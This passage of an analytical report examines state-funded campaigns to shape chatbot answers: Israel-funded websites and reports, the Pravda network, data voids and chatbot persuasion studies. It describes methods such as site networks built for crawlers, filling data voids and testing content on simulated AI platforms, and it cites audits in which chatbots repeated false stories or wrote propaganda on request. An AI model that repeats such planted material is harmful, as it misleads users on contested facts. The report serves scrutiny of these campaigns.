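- **Anthropic** told NPR that Claude should note when claims are disputed or when sources "carry a particular viewpoint". In reply to the Washington Examiner, which had asked about Parscale's websites, it also pointed out that search results vary.
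- **Google** rejected NPR's method. A spokesperson argued that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, but added that Google had already updated some of them.
- **Microsoft** replied that its answers are grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources.
- **Meta** described protections at every stage, from filtering training data to safety training.

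OpenAI's standard is hard to apply to the institute. A report that quotes the World Bank accurately is evidence-based in a sense, and "scientific support" doesn't determine which legal finding an answer should mention first. Anthropic's standard is more relevant, since a chatbot that followed it would tell users about the Israeli funding whenever it cited one of the institute's reports. The Post's test doesn't show whether Claude would disclose the funding, because Claude didn't cite the institute.

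Microsoft's advice to check the sources is sensible but leaves most of the checking to the user. NPR's results suggest that bad sources can mislead a chatbot that is meant to weigh them. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to reject a false story than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have caused the failures, or a shortage of good reporting on those stories may explain both the failures and the sources' presence. Wack's research found that AI tools make more mistakes where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which supports the second explanation at least in part.

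## What other state campaigns aimed at chatbots achieved

Outsiders have tested two older campaigns for longer than they have tested the Hanover Institute: the pro-Israel websites that Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, runs for Israel, and the much larger pro-Russian Pravda network. Chatbots have cited pages from both, and have repeated false stories that the Pravda network spread in 5% to 33% of their answers, depending largely on the questions asked. Nobody has shown that either campaign changed what chatbots say about a subject that reliable sources cover well.

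### Clock Tower X's contract

Clock Tower X works through the same Havas office as Piro, but its contract explicitly mentions chatbots. The Washington Examiner reports that in 2025 the company agreed to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations" and to run monthly search-optimization campaigns. "GPT framing", which is not a technical term, most likely means getting ChatGPT and similar chatbots to describe Israel in Israel's preferred terms. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* interpreted the phrase as an attempt to shape the data that models learn from, but it could equally refer to influencing what chatbots retrieve when they answer a question.

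The other known terms are more conventional. Clock Tower X promised 50 million impressions a month, and the Foreign Ministry wanted at least 80% of the content tailored to Generation Z on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and podcasts. The firm would also add pro-Israel messages to the output of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. Israel would judge the results partly by "sentiment movement", a measure of changes in opinion among the people reached. None of the reported targets is for chatbot citations.

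Piro's forms list an official named "Eran Shayovitch" without a title. He is almost certainly Eran Shayovich, who was Clock Tower X's contact and, according to The New Arab, chief of staff at Israel's Foreign Ministry. So at least one official who dealt with Piro had already dealt with a contractor whose contract covered chatbots. This makes it somewhat more likely that the ministry wanted the same from Piro, though it doesn't show that anyone asked for it.

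### How $6 million became $46.5 million

Israel first hired Clock Tower X for $6 million, at $1.5 million a month. A later contract provided a $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising. By May 2026 the firm had received over $15 million through Havas, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026).

In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new order with seven monthly items of $4.5 million each, from April to October, for a total of $31.5 million. Adding the first $15 million gives the $46.5 million that most news reports quote. Part of that sum was still scheduled for future payment when those reports appeared in July and August.

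All seven items in the June order are labelled "Digital Advertising", and the form describes a national campaign against antisemitism without mentioning AI. It is therefore also misleading to treat the whole sum as the price of influencing chatbots, as Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) seems to do.

Parscale passed about $13 million of the first $15 million to other companies, many of them run by political allies. SparkFire, which uses AI to hold text-message conversations with Americans, got $6 million. Just under $5 million went to a Republican strategist's firm for advertising, polling, consulting and media placement, and more than $500,000 went to a Salem subsidiary for ads. That leaves about $3.5 million of the $15 million for everything else, including the websites. Even if the websites cost only a small part of that,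 they may well have cost more than the Hanover Institute, whose reports probably cost no more than $100,000.

### The websites and Market Brew's simulation

Reporters counted between nine and eleven Clock Tower X websites during 2026, each with its own name and theme. Allyvia argues for the US-Israeli alliance, Paxpoint presents Israel as a country committed to peace, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal looks like a fact-checking service. The network published hundreds of posts. One claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations, and another casts doubt on accounts of the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl.

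Most of the sites attract only a few hundred visitors a month, which the Quincy Institute takes as a sign that they are meant for machines. Given the contract, that is probably mostly right. But SparkFire's text messages often link to Parscale's websites and videos, so somebody also wanted people to read them. Traffic may be low partly because few people clicked the links.

Market Brew, a company that models search engines and AI systems, designed the content. Parscale's firm has invested in the company. According to Axios, the team built a simulated AI platform and checked whether it picked up material from the sites. They found that the simulation favoured information with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure.

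The Hanover reports have all three features, but most advice on GEO recommends them, so the resemblance doesn't show that Piro copied Market Brew. The finding also depends on how accurate the simulation is. Market Brew doesn't have OpenAI's or Google's ranking rules, and a page that does well in a simulation of ChatGPT may do badly in ChatGPT.

Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, described a more modest aim than the contract does. He told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the work is "less about changing the conversation" than about making facts available for retrieval. That fairly describes what well-organized web pages can do, though as a contractor he may also be trying to make the work sound harmless.

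### Three tests of the sites

A few weeks into the 2026 war with Iran, the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. In April, Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas, using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them.

Drop Site News, an American investigative outlet, had more success in July when it asked Perplexity whether it was "beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel". Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites, according to *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), Correio do Brasil's Portuguese version of the report.

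These results are compatible. The failed attempts used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while the citations came from Perplexity and Copilot, which use different search systems. By July the sites had also been online three months longer than when Axios tried. Axios reported only one search, which would probably have found nothing even if ChatGPT cited the sites in one answer out of five.

The wording of Drop Site's question favoured Allyvia. "Enhance military cooperation" is a phrase supporters use, while a sceptic would be more likely to ask about military aid or arms sales. A search for that phrase will therefore tend to return pages by supporters.

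Perplexity's one-word answer is also weaker evidence of Allyvia's influence than it looks, because Perplexity could have found plenty of support for "yes" elsewhere. US governments of both parties have said for decades that military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States. Drop Site would have had to repeat the question with Allyvia excluded to learn whether it made a difference.

Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the site's connection to Israel, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The information was available to all five, because every Parscale site has a notice at the bottom that Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel". It is mildly encouraging that a chatbot can pass on a label in small print. But the question named the site, which gave the chatbots a reason to look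 into it. A user who asks about Gaza doesn't give them that reason, even if the answer includes a passage from Paxpoint.

A Perplexity spokesperson, Beejoli Shah, replied that the service gives citations and links so people can read the originals and draw their own conclusions.

### Whether the models were "trained" on the sites

The most serious claim about Clock Tower X is that AI models have already been trained on its material. Responsible Statecraft's article on the Hanover Institute said Drop Site had found that many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, had been "successfully trained" on data from the sites. An AI-written OECD entry, *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, also refers to deliberate manipulation of training data.

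Drop Site looked for Parscale's sites in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that many AI developers use for training data. It used Anthropic's Claude Fable to query the archive and count how often the sites appeared in the monthly snapshots, and its reporters then checked a sample by hand. The sites began to appear in early 2026.

That shows that developers could have trained models on the pages, but not that any did. As evidence of Common Crawl's importance, Drop Site says it supplied 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020. That is roughly its share of the text OpenAI collected, but OpenAI drew on it less heavily in training, so it made up about 60% of the text used to train the model. OpenAI had also filtered the archive first, cutting 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Websites that few others link to are among the most likely to be removed by such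 a filter. OpenAI doesn't publish the equivalent figures for its current models.

The amount of text is also tiny. Drop Site itself calls it "a drop in the bucket" of Common Crawl's data. Common Crawl says its October 2026 snapshot alone has 2.16 billion pages, so a thousand pages from Parscale's sites would be about one in two million. Drop Site responds to this objection by citing the 250-document experiment, but that result was for a rare trigger phrase, not for opinions on a widely discussed subject.

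The citations are not evidence of training either. Perplexity finds the pages it cites through search, so it would list Allyvia as a source even if no model had ever trained on it. The special mention of Copilot also suggests that search is the explanation. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so if those models had learned the sites' content in training, ChatGPT should show similar signs. A clearer difference between Copilot and ChatGPT is that Copilot uses Microsoft's own search engine, Bing.

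To properly test whether a chatbot was trained on Parscale's sites, a researcher could switch off web search and ask about a claim or phrase that appears only there. If the chatbot could reproduce it and an older model from the same company could not, training would be the likely explanation. Asking the chatbot what it was trained on would not help, because a model has no reliable access to that information. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence shows only that some chatbots cite the sites and that the sites are available for training.

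### The Pravda network

The Pravda network better shows what large volumes of text can do. It consists of about 150 websites, none connected to the old Soviet newspaper, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian, with web addresses referring to regions of Ukraine. France's agency for countering foreign digital interference found that a company in occupied Crimea maintained the network.

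The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The network had published millions of items, many of them repetitive and of little use to a reader.

A month later NewsGuard published an audit that made the network famous. NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways, which produced 450 answers. According to InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry service that monitors disinformation, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. All ten repeated at least one story, and seven linked directly to Pravda articles.

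Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern and at King's College London got much lower figures when they put 13 prompts to four chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned a Pravda site.

| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
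|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false stories, each asked in three ways | 33.6% repeated the story, 18.2% gave no answer |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | 10 | False stories from the Pravda network | 24% did one or the other |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) | 13 prompts, asked from Manchester and Bern | 5% repeated disinformation, 8% mentioned a Pravda site |

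The May figure comes from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). It counts answers in which a chatbot failed to respond, so the comparable figure for March is 52%, not 33%. If the two sets of stories were equally difficult, the failure rate fell by more than half in two months. NPR's test of Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories in July 2026 also found a failure rate of about a quarter, so there may have been little progress since the May test.

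### Why the rates differ so much

NewsGuard picked stories it already knew the network had spread. It asked chatbots about them as an ordinary user would, as someone who assumed they were true, and as someone who wanted help spreading them. A chatbot that writes the requested article in the third case has misbehaved, but it hasn't misled the person who asked. NewsGuard was in effect testing how chatbots perform under attack, so its 33% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user meets Russian disinformation.

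Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots some of NewsGuard's questions and others on Kremlin-linked subjects. They found that mentions of Pravda sites were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered, and that most answers mentioning the sites did so to debunk them. They concluded that data voids explained the problem better than grooming did.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose a share *w* of the questions fall into data voids, where chatbots repeat the false story at a rate *a*, and the rest are well covered, where they repeat it at a lower rate *b*. The overall rate is

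*w* · *a* + (1 − *w*) · *b*

Suppose *a* is 50% and *b* is 2%. If 65% of the questions fall into voids, the audit will report a rate of about 33%, and if 6% do, about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two honest audits of the same chatbots could produce both headlines.

Timing probably mattered too. One of the false stories in NewsGuard's audit was that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In Alyukov and colleagues' appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), the question about that ban produced no mentions of Pravda sites. By then, NewsGuard and others had published debunkings, and a chatbot searching for the story would find those. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest with the same result. ChatGPT and Copilot called this story and another from the audit false, and linked to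 fact-checkers. An audit that attracts press coverage helps to close the data voids it finds, so repeating it will tend to produce a lower rate.

The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, though 13 prompts are too few for a precise estimate. But the contrast between data voids and grooming is exaggerated, because the two are often parts of the same explanation. A data void explains why a chatbot relied on a bad page, but in this case the page was there because somebody had published millions of items. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes that earlier research describes targeting data voids as a way of grooming models.

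The researchers are more convincing about the size of the threat. In Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, they point out that disinformation is likely to appear only when a user asks in specific terms about an obscure subject that credible outlets have ignored. Few people ask such questions by chance. They are more likely to ask after seeing the story elsewhere, in which case the chatbot's answer confirms or corrects the rumour.

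### Pravda pages as training data

NewsGuard and Alyukov's team tested live chatbots, so search could explain most of what they found. The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

Common Crawl had archived 37 articles from the network's English-language site by November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network helps crawlers with a sitemap, a file that lists its pages. DFRLab overstates the effect when it concludes that this concentration will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Those 40,000 articles make up about one in 50,000 pages in a single monthly snapshot, and the audit's own results show that archived pages often leave no detectable trace.

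DFRLab tested for such traces with Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta that has not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue word for word. If it could, it had almost certainly seen the text in training. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material, so the researchers had to use older propaganda:

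- **RT:** Llama reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- **Doppelgänger:** Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to this long-running Russian operation, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of the site's content.
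- **Glassbridge:** This group of Chinese public relations firms built web pages that load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. Llama did reproduce some press releases that the group had published in plain form.

Repetition seems to have mattered more than volume. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, and an RT article on a popular conspiracy theory will have had many copies on other websites, beyond the 17 in the archive. Most of Doppelgänger's pages probably had few copies, and Meta's filters may have removed them.

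Testing for memorization is also much better at showing that a text was in the training data than at showing how the text affected the model. A model that can recite RT's coverage of the laboratories may also have been trained on hundreds of articles that reject the story, and a chatbot built on it may well tell users that the story is false. A text that the model can't recite may still have had an effect, because a model can pick up an idea without the exact words.

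This suggests that a future model is more likely to memorize a passage from the Hanover Institute's reports than a whole report. Each report exists in only a few copies, but the institute cited one study of Facebook comments 454 times. If developers' filters don't remove the repetition, a model is more likely to memorize that study's figures than anything else in the collection. DFRLab's method could test this once someone releases a large open model trained on text from after August 2026. Researchers can already check whether Common Crawl has archived the reports, but nobody seems to have published the result.

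### The International Burke Institute

Like the Hanover Institute, the International Burke Institute looks like a research body, but the Burke Institute belongs to a covert operation. It presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes it in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI found that people in Russia had used ChatGPT, through software that hid their location, to write social media posts promoting the institute.

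The site has research papers, a list of affiliated experts and a "sovereignty" index that ranks Russia high and Western countries low. At least three of the experts were current or former Council staff, and none had heard of the institute. Much of the academic work appears to be copied and credited to the wrong authors. The site lists UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denies. The institute published an angry, unsigned reply to press coverage, and the site names no founder or leader.

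The Hanover Institute also has no named leader, but it cites real studies under their real authors' names, claims no outside experts, and states in small print who paid. The Burke Institute's borrowed names make it look more convincing at first glance, but made it easier to expose, because each person named could say they had nothing to do with it.

The operation had little effect on people. Most of its posts got few views, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of level three on a six-level scale of reach. Brandt is more concerned about what the operators built, and about how cheaply AI let them produce posts in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns.

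Brandt reports no test of whether chatbots cite the Burke Institute, and the posts targeted people on social media. However, Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. A chatbot searching the web is more likely to rely on a well-known academic site than on a new institute's own pages, and developers value such sites as training data. A paper placed there would benefit from the site's existing reputation, while the Hanover Institute would have to build its own.

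OpenAI could uncover the operation because the operators were its customers. It may also have records on the Hanover reports if their writers used ChatGPT, but Piro registered openly, so OpenAI would have less to expose.

### Where Gaza has data voids

A new false story creates its own data void. Nobody writes that Zelensky has not banned Truth Social until somebody claims that he has, so for a few days the only pages on the subject are false. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how another Russian operation, Storm-1516, uses this. The operators spread a story across fringe outlets with the same distinctive terms, until an AI system that searches for those terms finds mostly their version.

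The Hanover Institute mostly argues about real events that thousands of journalists, lawyers and aid workers have described. It is therefore in a much weaker position to influence chatbots' answers on the best-known questions it covers than the Pravda network was with an invented story.

But even a well-covered subject can include questions that few pages answer directly. CTech lists "Are Jews foreign occupiers of Israel?" among the institute's headlines. Historians have written much about Jewish history in the region, but few have answered that question in those words, because it is a slogan turned into a question. The same is true of "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?", which Perplexity answered by drawing heavily on a Hanover report, and to some extent of Drop Site's question about enhancing military cooperation. All these questions use one side's wording, so the pages that match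 them best are likely to come from people who care about the slogan.

Chatbots can close some of these gaps in wording by rewriting the question and comparing meanings, which can match "most moral army" with a report on the laws of war. A page that fills such a gap may be cited among others, but it is less likely to be the only source a chatbot can use than a page that tells a newly invented story.

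Researchers could test this explanation by searching for each of the 124 questions in the institute's headlines, counting the credible pages that answer it directly, and checking which questions lead chatbots to cite the institute. If data voids are the reason, chatbots should cite the institute mostly on questions with few such pages, and less often when the same questions are put in more ordinary words. If ChatGPT cited the institute just as often on genocide as on slogans, the explanation would have to be something else, such as the format of the reports or the way ChatGPT's search treats new sites.

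## Whether slanted chatbot answers change public opinion

Chatbots can change people's political opinions, at least for a while, according to experiments with tens of thousands of people. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. An ordinary chatbot that finds a Hanover report while answering a question has no such instruction, and nobody has measured how its answers affect readers.

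### How many people could have seen such an answer

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, as Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. Only 13%, or roughly 35 million people, used them to get news.

The 13% probably leaves out some people who ask chatbots about Gaza, because someone asking whether Israel is starving civilians may think of it as looking something up rather than getting news. In the same survey, 42% said they use chatbots to search for information, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Pew also found that 60% of adults read AI-written summaries in search results, according to Digital Applied's *Pew 2026* (2026), so many people see AI answers without opening a chatbot.

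Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of American adults report using ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 6% for Claude. Perplexity, the only chatbot that cited the institute in two news organizations' tests, is not on Pew's list.

According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. Young Americans are also the age group most critical of Israel, so chatbots reach many of the people whose views Israel would most like to change.

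No recent survey seems to have asked how often chatbot users open the cited sources. The closest evidence comes from Pew, which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. People may click more often in ChatGPT, where they have chosen to ask a question and may want to check the answer. But if their habits are at all similar, very few readers of an answer that cites the Hanover Institute will reach the small print about Israel's role.

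### Experiments with chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

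The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI. It moved them by about 7 points, judging from the reported gap between the effects of messages and conversations. Reading one message is closer to asking a chatbot a single question and reading the reply, though these messages were deliberately one-sided.

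In the other large study, published in Nature, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat for about six minutes with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) write in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the larger shift is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

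*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month. The effect was much larger, reaching double digits, when Lin's team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had firm views on Trump by 2024, but fewer had thought much about psychedelics.

Israel probably falls between the two. Many Americans have a settled opinion of the country, but few know what standard of proof the International Criminal Court requires for an arrest warrant. A chatbot answer could therefore change what someone believes about the court without changing how they feel about Israel.

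### Facts as a means of persuasion

Both teams found that factual claims were among the models' most effective means of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, and telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

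This is the best experimental support for the institute's practice of filling its reports with statistics. If a chatbot passes those statistics on, its readers get the kind of material that persuaded people in the experiments. But the link between claims and persuasion is less certain than it looks, because the researchers mostly compared a handful of strategies that also differed in other ways.

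The most persuasive models also made more false claims, but the falsehoods don't seem to have made them more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. A campaign that uses accurate but carefully selected figures may therefore lose little persuasiveness by avoiding outright lies.

### How far these results apply to the Hanover reports

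The models in these experiments argued for one side throughout. ChatGPT normally draws on several sources and tries to describe more than one view, so a Hanover passage may appear next to a UN finding that contradicts it. Such an answer should change readers' opinions less than the models in the experiments did, perhaps much less.

But Lin's results could also understate how much slanted answers sway ordinary users. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which may have put some of them on their guard. Someone who asks ChatGPT about Gaza expects information and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

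Outside an experiment, people can also ignore a chatbot or hear the other side elsewhere. Hackenburg's team doubts that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations without being paid.

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a conversation is than a single message. In Hackenburg's experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's result is more convincing because the sample was much larger. If Argyle's team is right, a single answer is nearly as persuasive as a conversation.

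Israel is also paying for SparkFire's AI text-message conversations with Americans, which are much closer to these experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with human persuaders, including four world debating champions, in similar text conversations. Its results are therefore more relevant to SparkFire's work than to a website built to be quoted by chatbots.

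### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

A few experiments come closer to the Hanover case. In 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with chatbots that had not been told to persuade anyone. The models leaned towards Biden, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. A model's slant can affect people even when nobody has told it to persuade them, though the slant in this study came from the model itself, unlike in the Hanover case.

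In another experiment that year, Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans use a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot while making political decisions. People tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when they belonged to the other party. The researchers chose issues that most participants knew little about, so the result is more relevant to the institute's obscure questions than to the question of genocide.

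*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published in 2022, tested how getting a single slanted answer to a question affects people's opinions. In one experiment, 1,138 US voters asked a simulated voice assistant about two Australian politicians, and many shifted towards the candidate the answers favoured. But Americans rarely have firm opinions about Australian politicians, and the researchers had slanted the answers completely.

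None of these experiments tests an otherwise ordinary answer in which one of several sources is slanted. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read an answer written with or without a Hanover passage among its sources. The effect would probably be small, so the test would need a large sample. If people's ratings of Israel have a standard deviation of about 30 points on a 100-point scale, and ratings before and after reading have a correlation of 0.9, researchers would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift. A team like Hackenburg's could easily run a study of that size.

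### American opinion of Israel in 2026

Every major poll this year has found Israel losing support in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans* (2026) found that 60% of adults had an unfavourable view of the country. Gallup's *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* found that more people sympathized with the Palestinians than with the Israelis for the first time since the annual series began in 2001, though the gap was not statistically significant. JTA's *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown more negative, survey finds* (2026) reports the results of a separate Pew question about the Israeli people.

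| Poll (2026) | Question | Result | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February | Which side do you sympathize with more? | Palestinians 41%, Israelis 36% | Palestinians 33%, Israelis 46% |
| Pew, 23–29 March (3,507 adults) | View of Israel | 60% unfavourable, 37% favourable | 53% unfavourable, 45% favourable |
| Pew, 4–17 May (12,574 adults) | View of the Israeli people | 42% unfavourable, 52% favourable | Not reported |

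The decline has spread from Democrats to younger Republicans. Pew found that 57% of Republicans under 50 now view Israel unfavourably, up from 50% a year earlier, while large majorities of older Republicans still view it positively. In Gallup's poll, 53% of adults aged 18 to 34 sympathized more with the Palestinians and 23% with the Israelis. Among those aged 55 and over, 49% sympathized more with the Israelis and 31% with the Palestinians.

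According to Axios, Parscale thought AI platforms fuelled negative sentiment about Israel by relying mainly on anti-Israel information. This doesn't fit well as the main explanation for the decline, because Gallup found that the Israelis' lead began to shrink in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Chatbots could still have contributed to the later decline.

### Why the polls can't show whether the campaign worked

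All three polls took place before the Hanover Institute began publishing in August, so they can only show the situation that Israel was trying to change, not any effect of the institute's reports.

Later polls won't settle the question either. Israel's rating could fall again in 2027 even if the campaign slowed the decline, or it could recover because of a new government or a peace agreement. To isolate the campaign's effect, researchers would need a comparable group of Americans whom it could not reach, and no such group exists because the website is public.

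Events are also likely to move public opinion far more than a single website would. Pew conducted its March poll about a month into the American and Israeli war with Iran. Gallup's February poll, taken after the October 2025 ceasefire in Gaza, still showed sympathy moving away from Israel, so opinion doesn't necessarily recover when fighting stops.

By a rough calculation, the campaign's effect would be hard to detect in polls. Suppose everyone in the 13% of adults who get news from chatbots asked ten questions about the conflict, and 5% of the answers drew on a Hanover report. About 40% of this group (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or 5% of all adults, would see at least one such answer. If it moved each of them by three points on a 100-point scale, about as much as in the US election experiment, the national average would move by less than 0.2 points. Two polls the size of Pew's in March have to differ by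 nearly three percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A shift on the scale and a change in the percentage who dislike Israel are different measures, but the gap between 0.2 and three is too large for that to matter much.

Comparing the opinions of chatbot users with those of other people would be misleading, because ChatGPT's users are younger than average and younger people are more critical of Israel. The comparison could make it look as though ChatGPT had turned its users against the country. Interviewing the same people repeatedly and recording what they ask chatbots would be better, but other differences between them could still affect the results.

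### The Israeli argument over value for money

Israeli government officials admitted in Ynet's Hebrew article that the results were poor, which is the most direct criticism from inside the government. The article's introduction doesn't name the officials or explain how they judged the results, so they could have meant chatbots' answers, American opinion or both.

Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States, and $1 billion worldwide. Ynet reported on a $145 million Foreign Ministry campaign that included Parscale's work. The July order that probably paid for most of the Hanover reports was worth $100,000, less than a thousandth of the $145 million. A project this cheap could be worthwhile for Israel even if it achieved very little, while the larger campaigns would have to achieve much more to justify their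 cost.

L'Orient Today's *When a pro-Israeli bot turns against its own* describes an earlier project that went wrong. FactFinderAI, a pro-Israel social media bot, ended up supporting recognition of a Palestinian state and called Israeli soldiers "white settlers in apartheid Israel". The article also cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that the government had allocated at least 2 million shekels (about $550,000) to publicity projects using AI.

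The Hanover reports also risked damaging Israel's reputation, because the institute's exposure led to weeks of articles about a "fake think tank". A full assessment of the reports' effects would have to include this damage, which nobody has measured.

Other critics think that spending money on better publicity would not help, because the real problem is Israel's actions. Aharon Porath, writing in +972 Magazine, which is strongly critical of the Israeli government, attributes the fall in Israel's standing to its far-right government and to what Porath calls the genocide in Gaza.

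The polls give this view some support. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* (2026) reports that in May, 52% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the Israeli people, but most had an unfavourable opinion of the Israeli government. This is what one would expect if people were reacting to the government's decisions. However, opinions of the Israeli people have also worsened, and opinions of the Palestinian people have hardly changed since 2022. Americans also learn about Israel's actions through news reports, social media and chatbots, so the polls can't cleanly separate the effect of a policy from the effect of its coverage.

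### The defenders' reply

The campaign's defenders could fairly argue that national polls are the wrong test. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes people's votes by less than one percentage point. Few people would expect a $100,000 advertising contract to reverse in three weeks a decline that began in 2019.

Some of them, including Rosenberg and Market Brew's Stouffer, have also described a more modest goal of making accurate facts available. By that standard, a citation in ChatGPT is a success whatever the reader thinks of it. But Piro told the Justice Department that it aimed to educate the American public, so it's reasonable to ask whether the public learned anything.

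Their strongest argument is that chatbots were never neutral. If models already draw heavily on Israel's critics, and on media funded by states such as Qatar, then a government that publishes nothing leaves the subject to its opponents. Ofir Barel (2023), a researcher at Tel Aviv University, made a related argument in a Hebrew paper on AI in public diplomacy, saying that Israel could use the technology to respond faster to hostile influence campaigns online. The need to answer opponents is a good reason for Israel to publish its views, but a weaker defence of publishing them under the name of an institute whose readers may not realize that the views are Israel's.

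LaPam, the client, may eventually have better evidence than anyone else. Piro's April order included money for outside measurement, and if Piro tested its videos on randomly chosen viewers, LaPam could learn how much the videos changed people's minds. It would still need a separate experiment for the Hanover reports, because most of their audience would see them only as a few sentences in a chatbot's answer.
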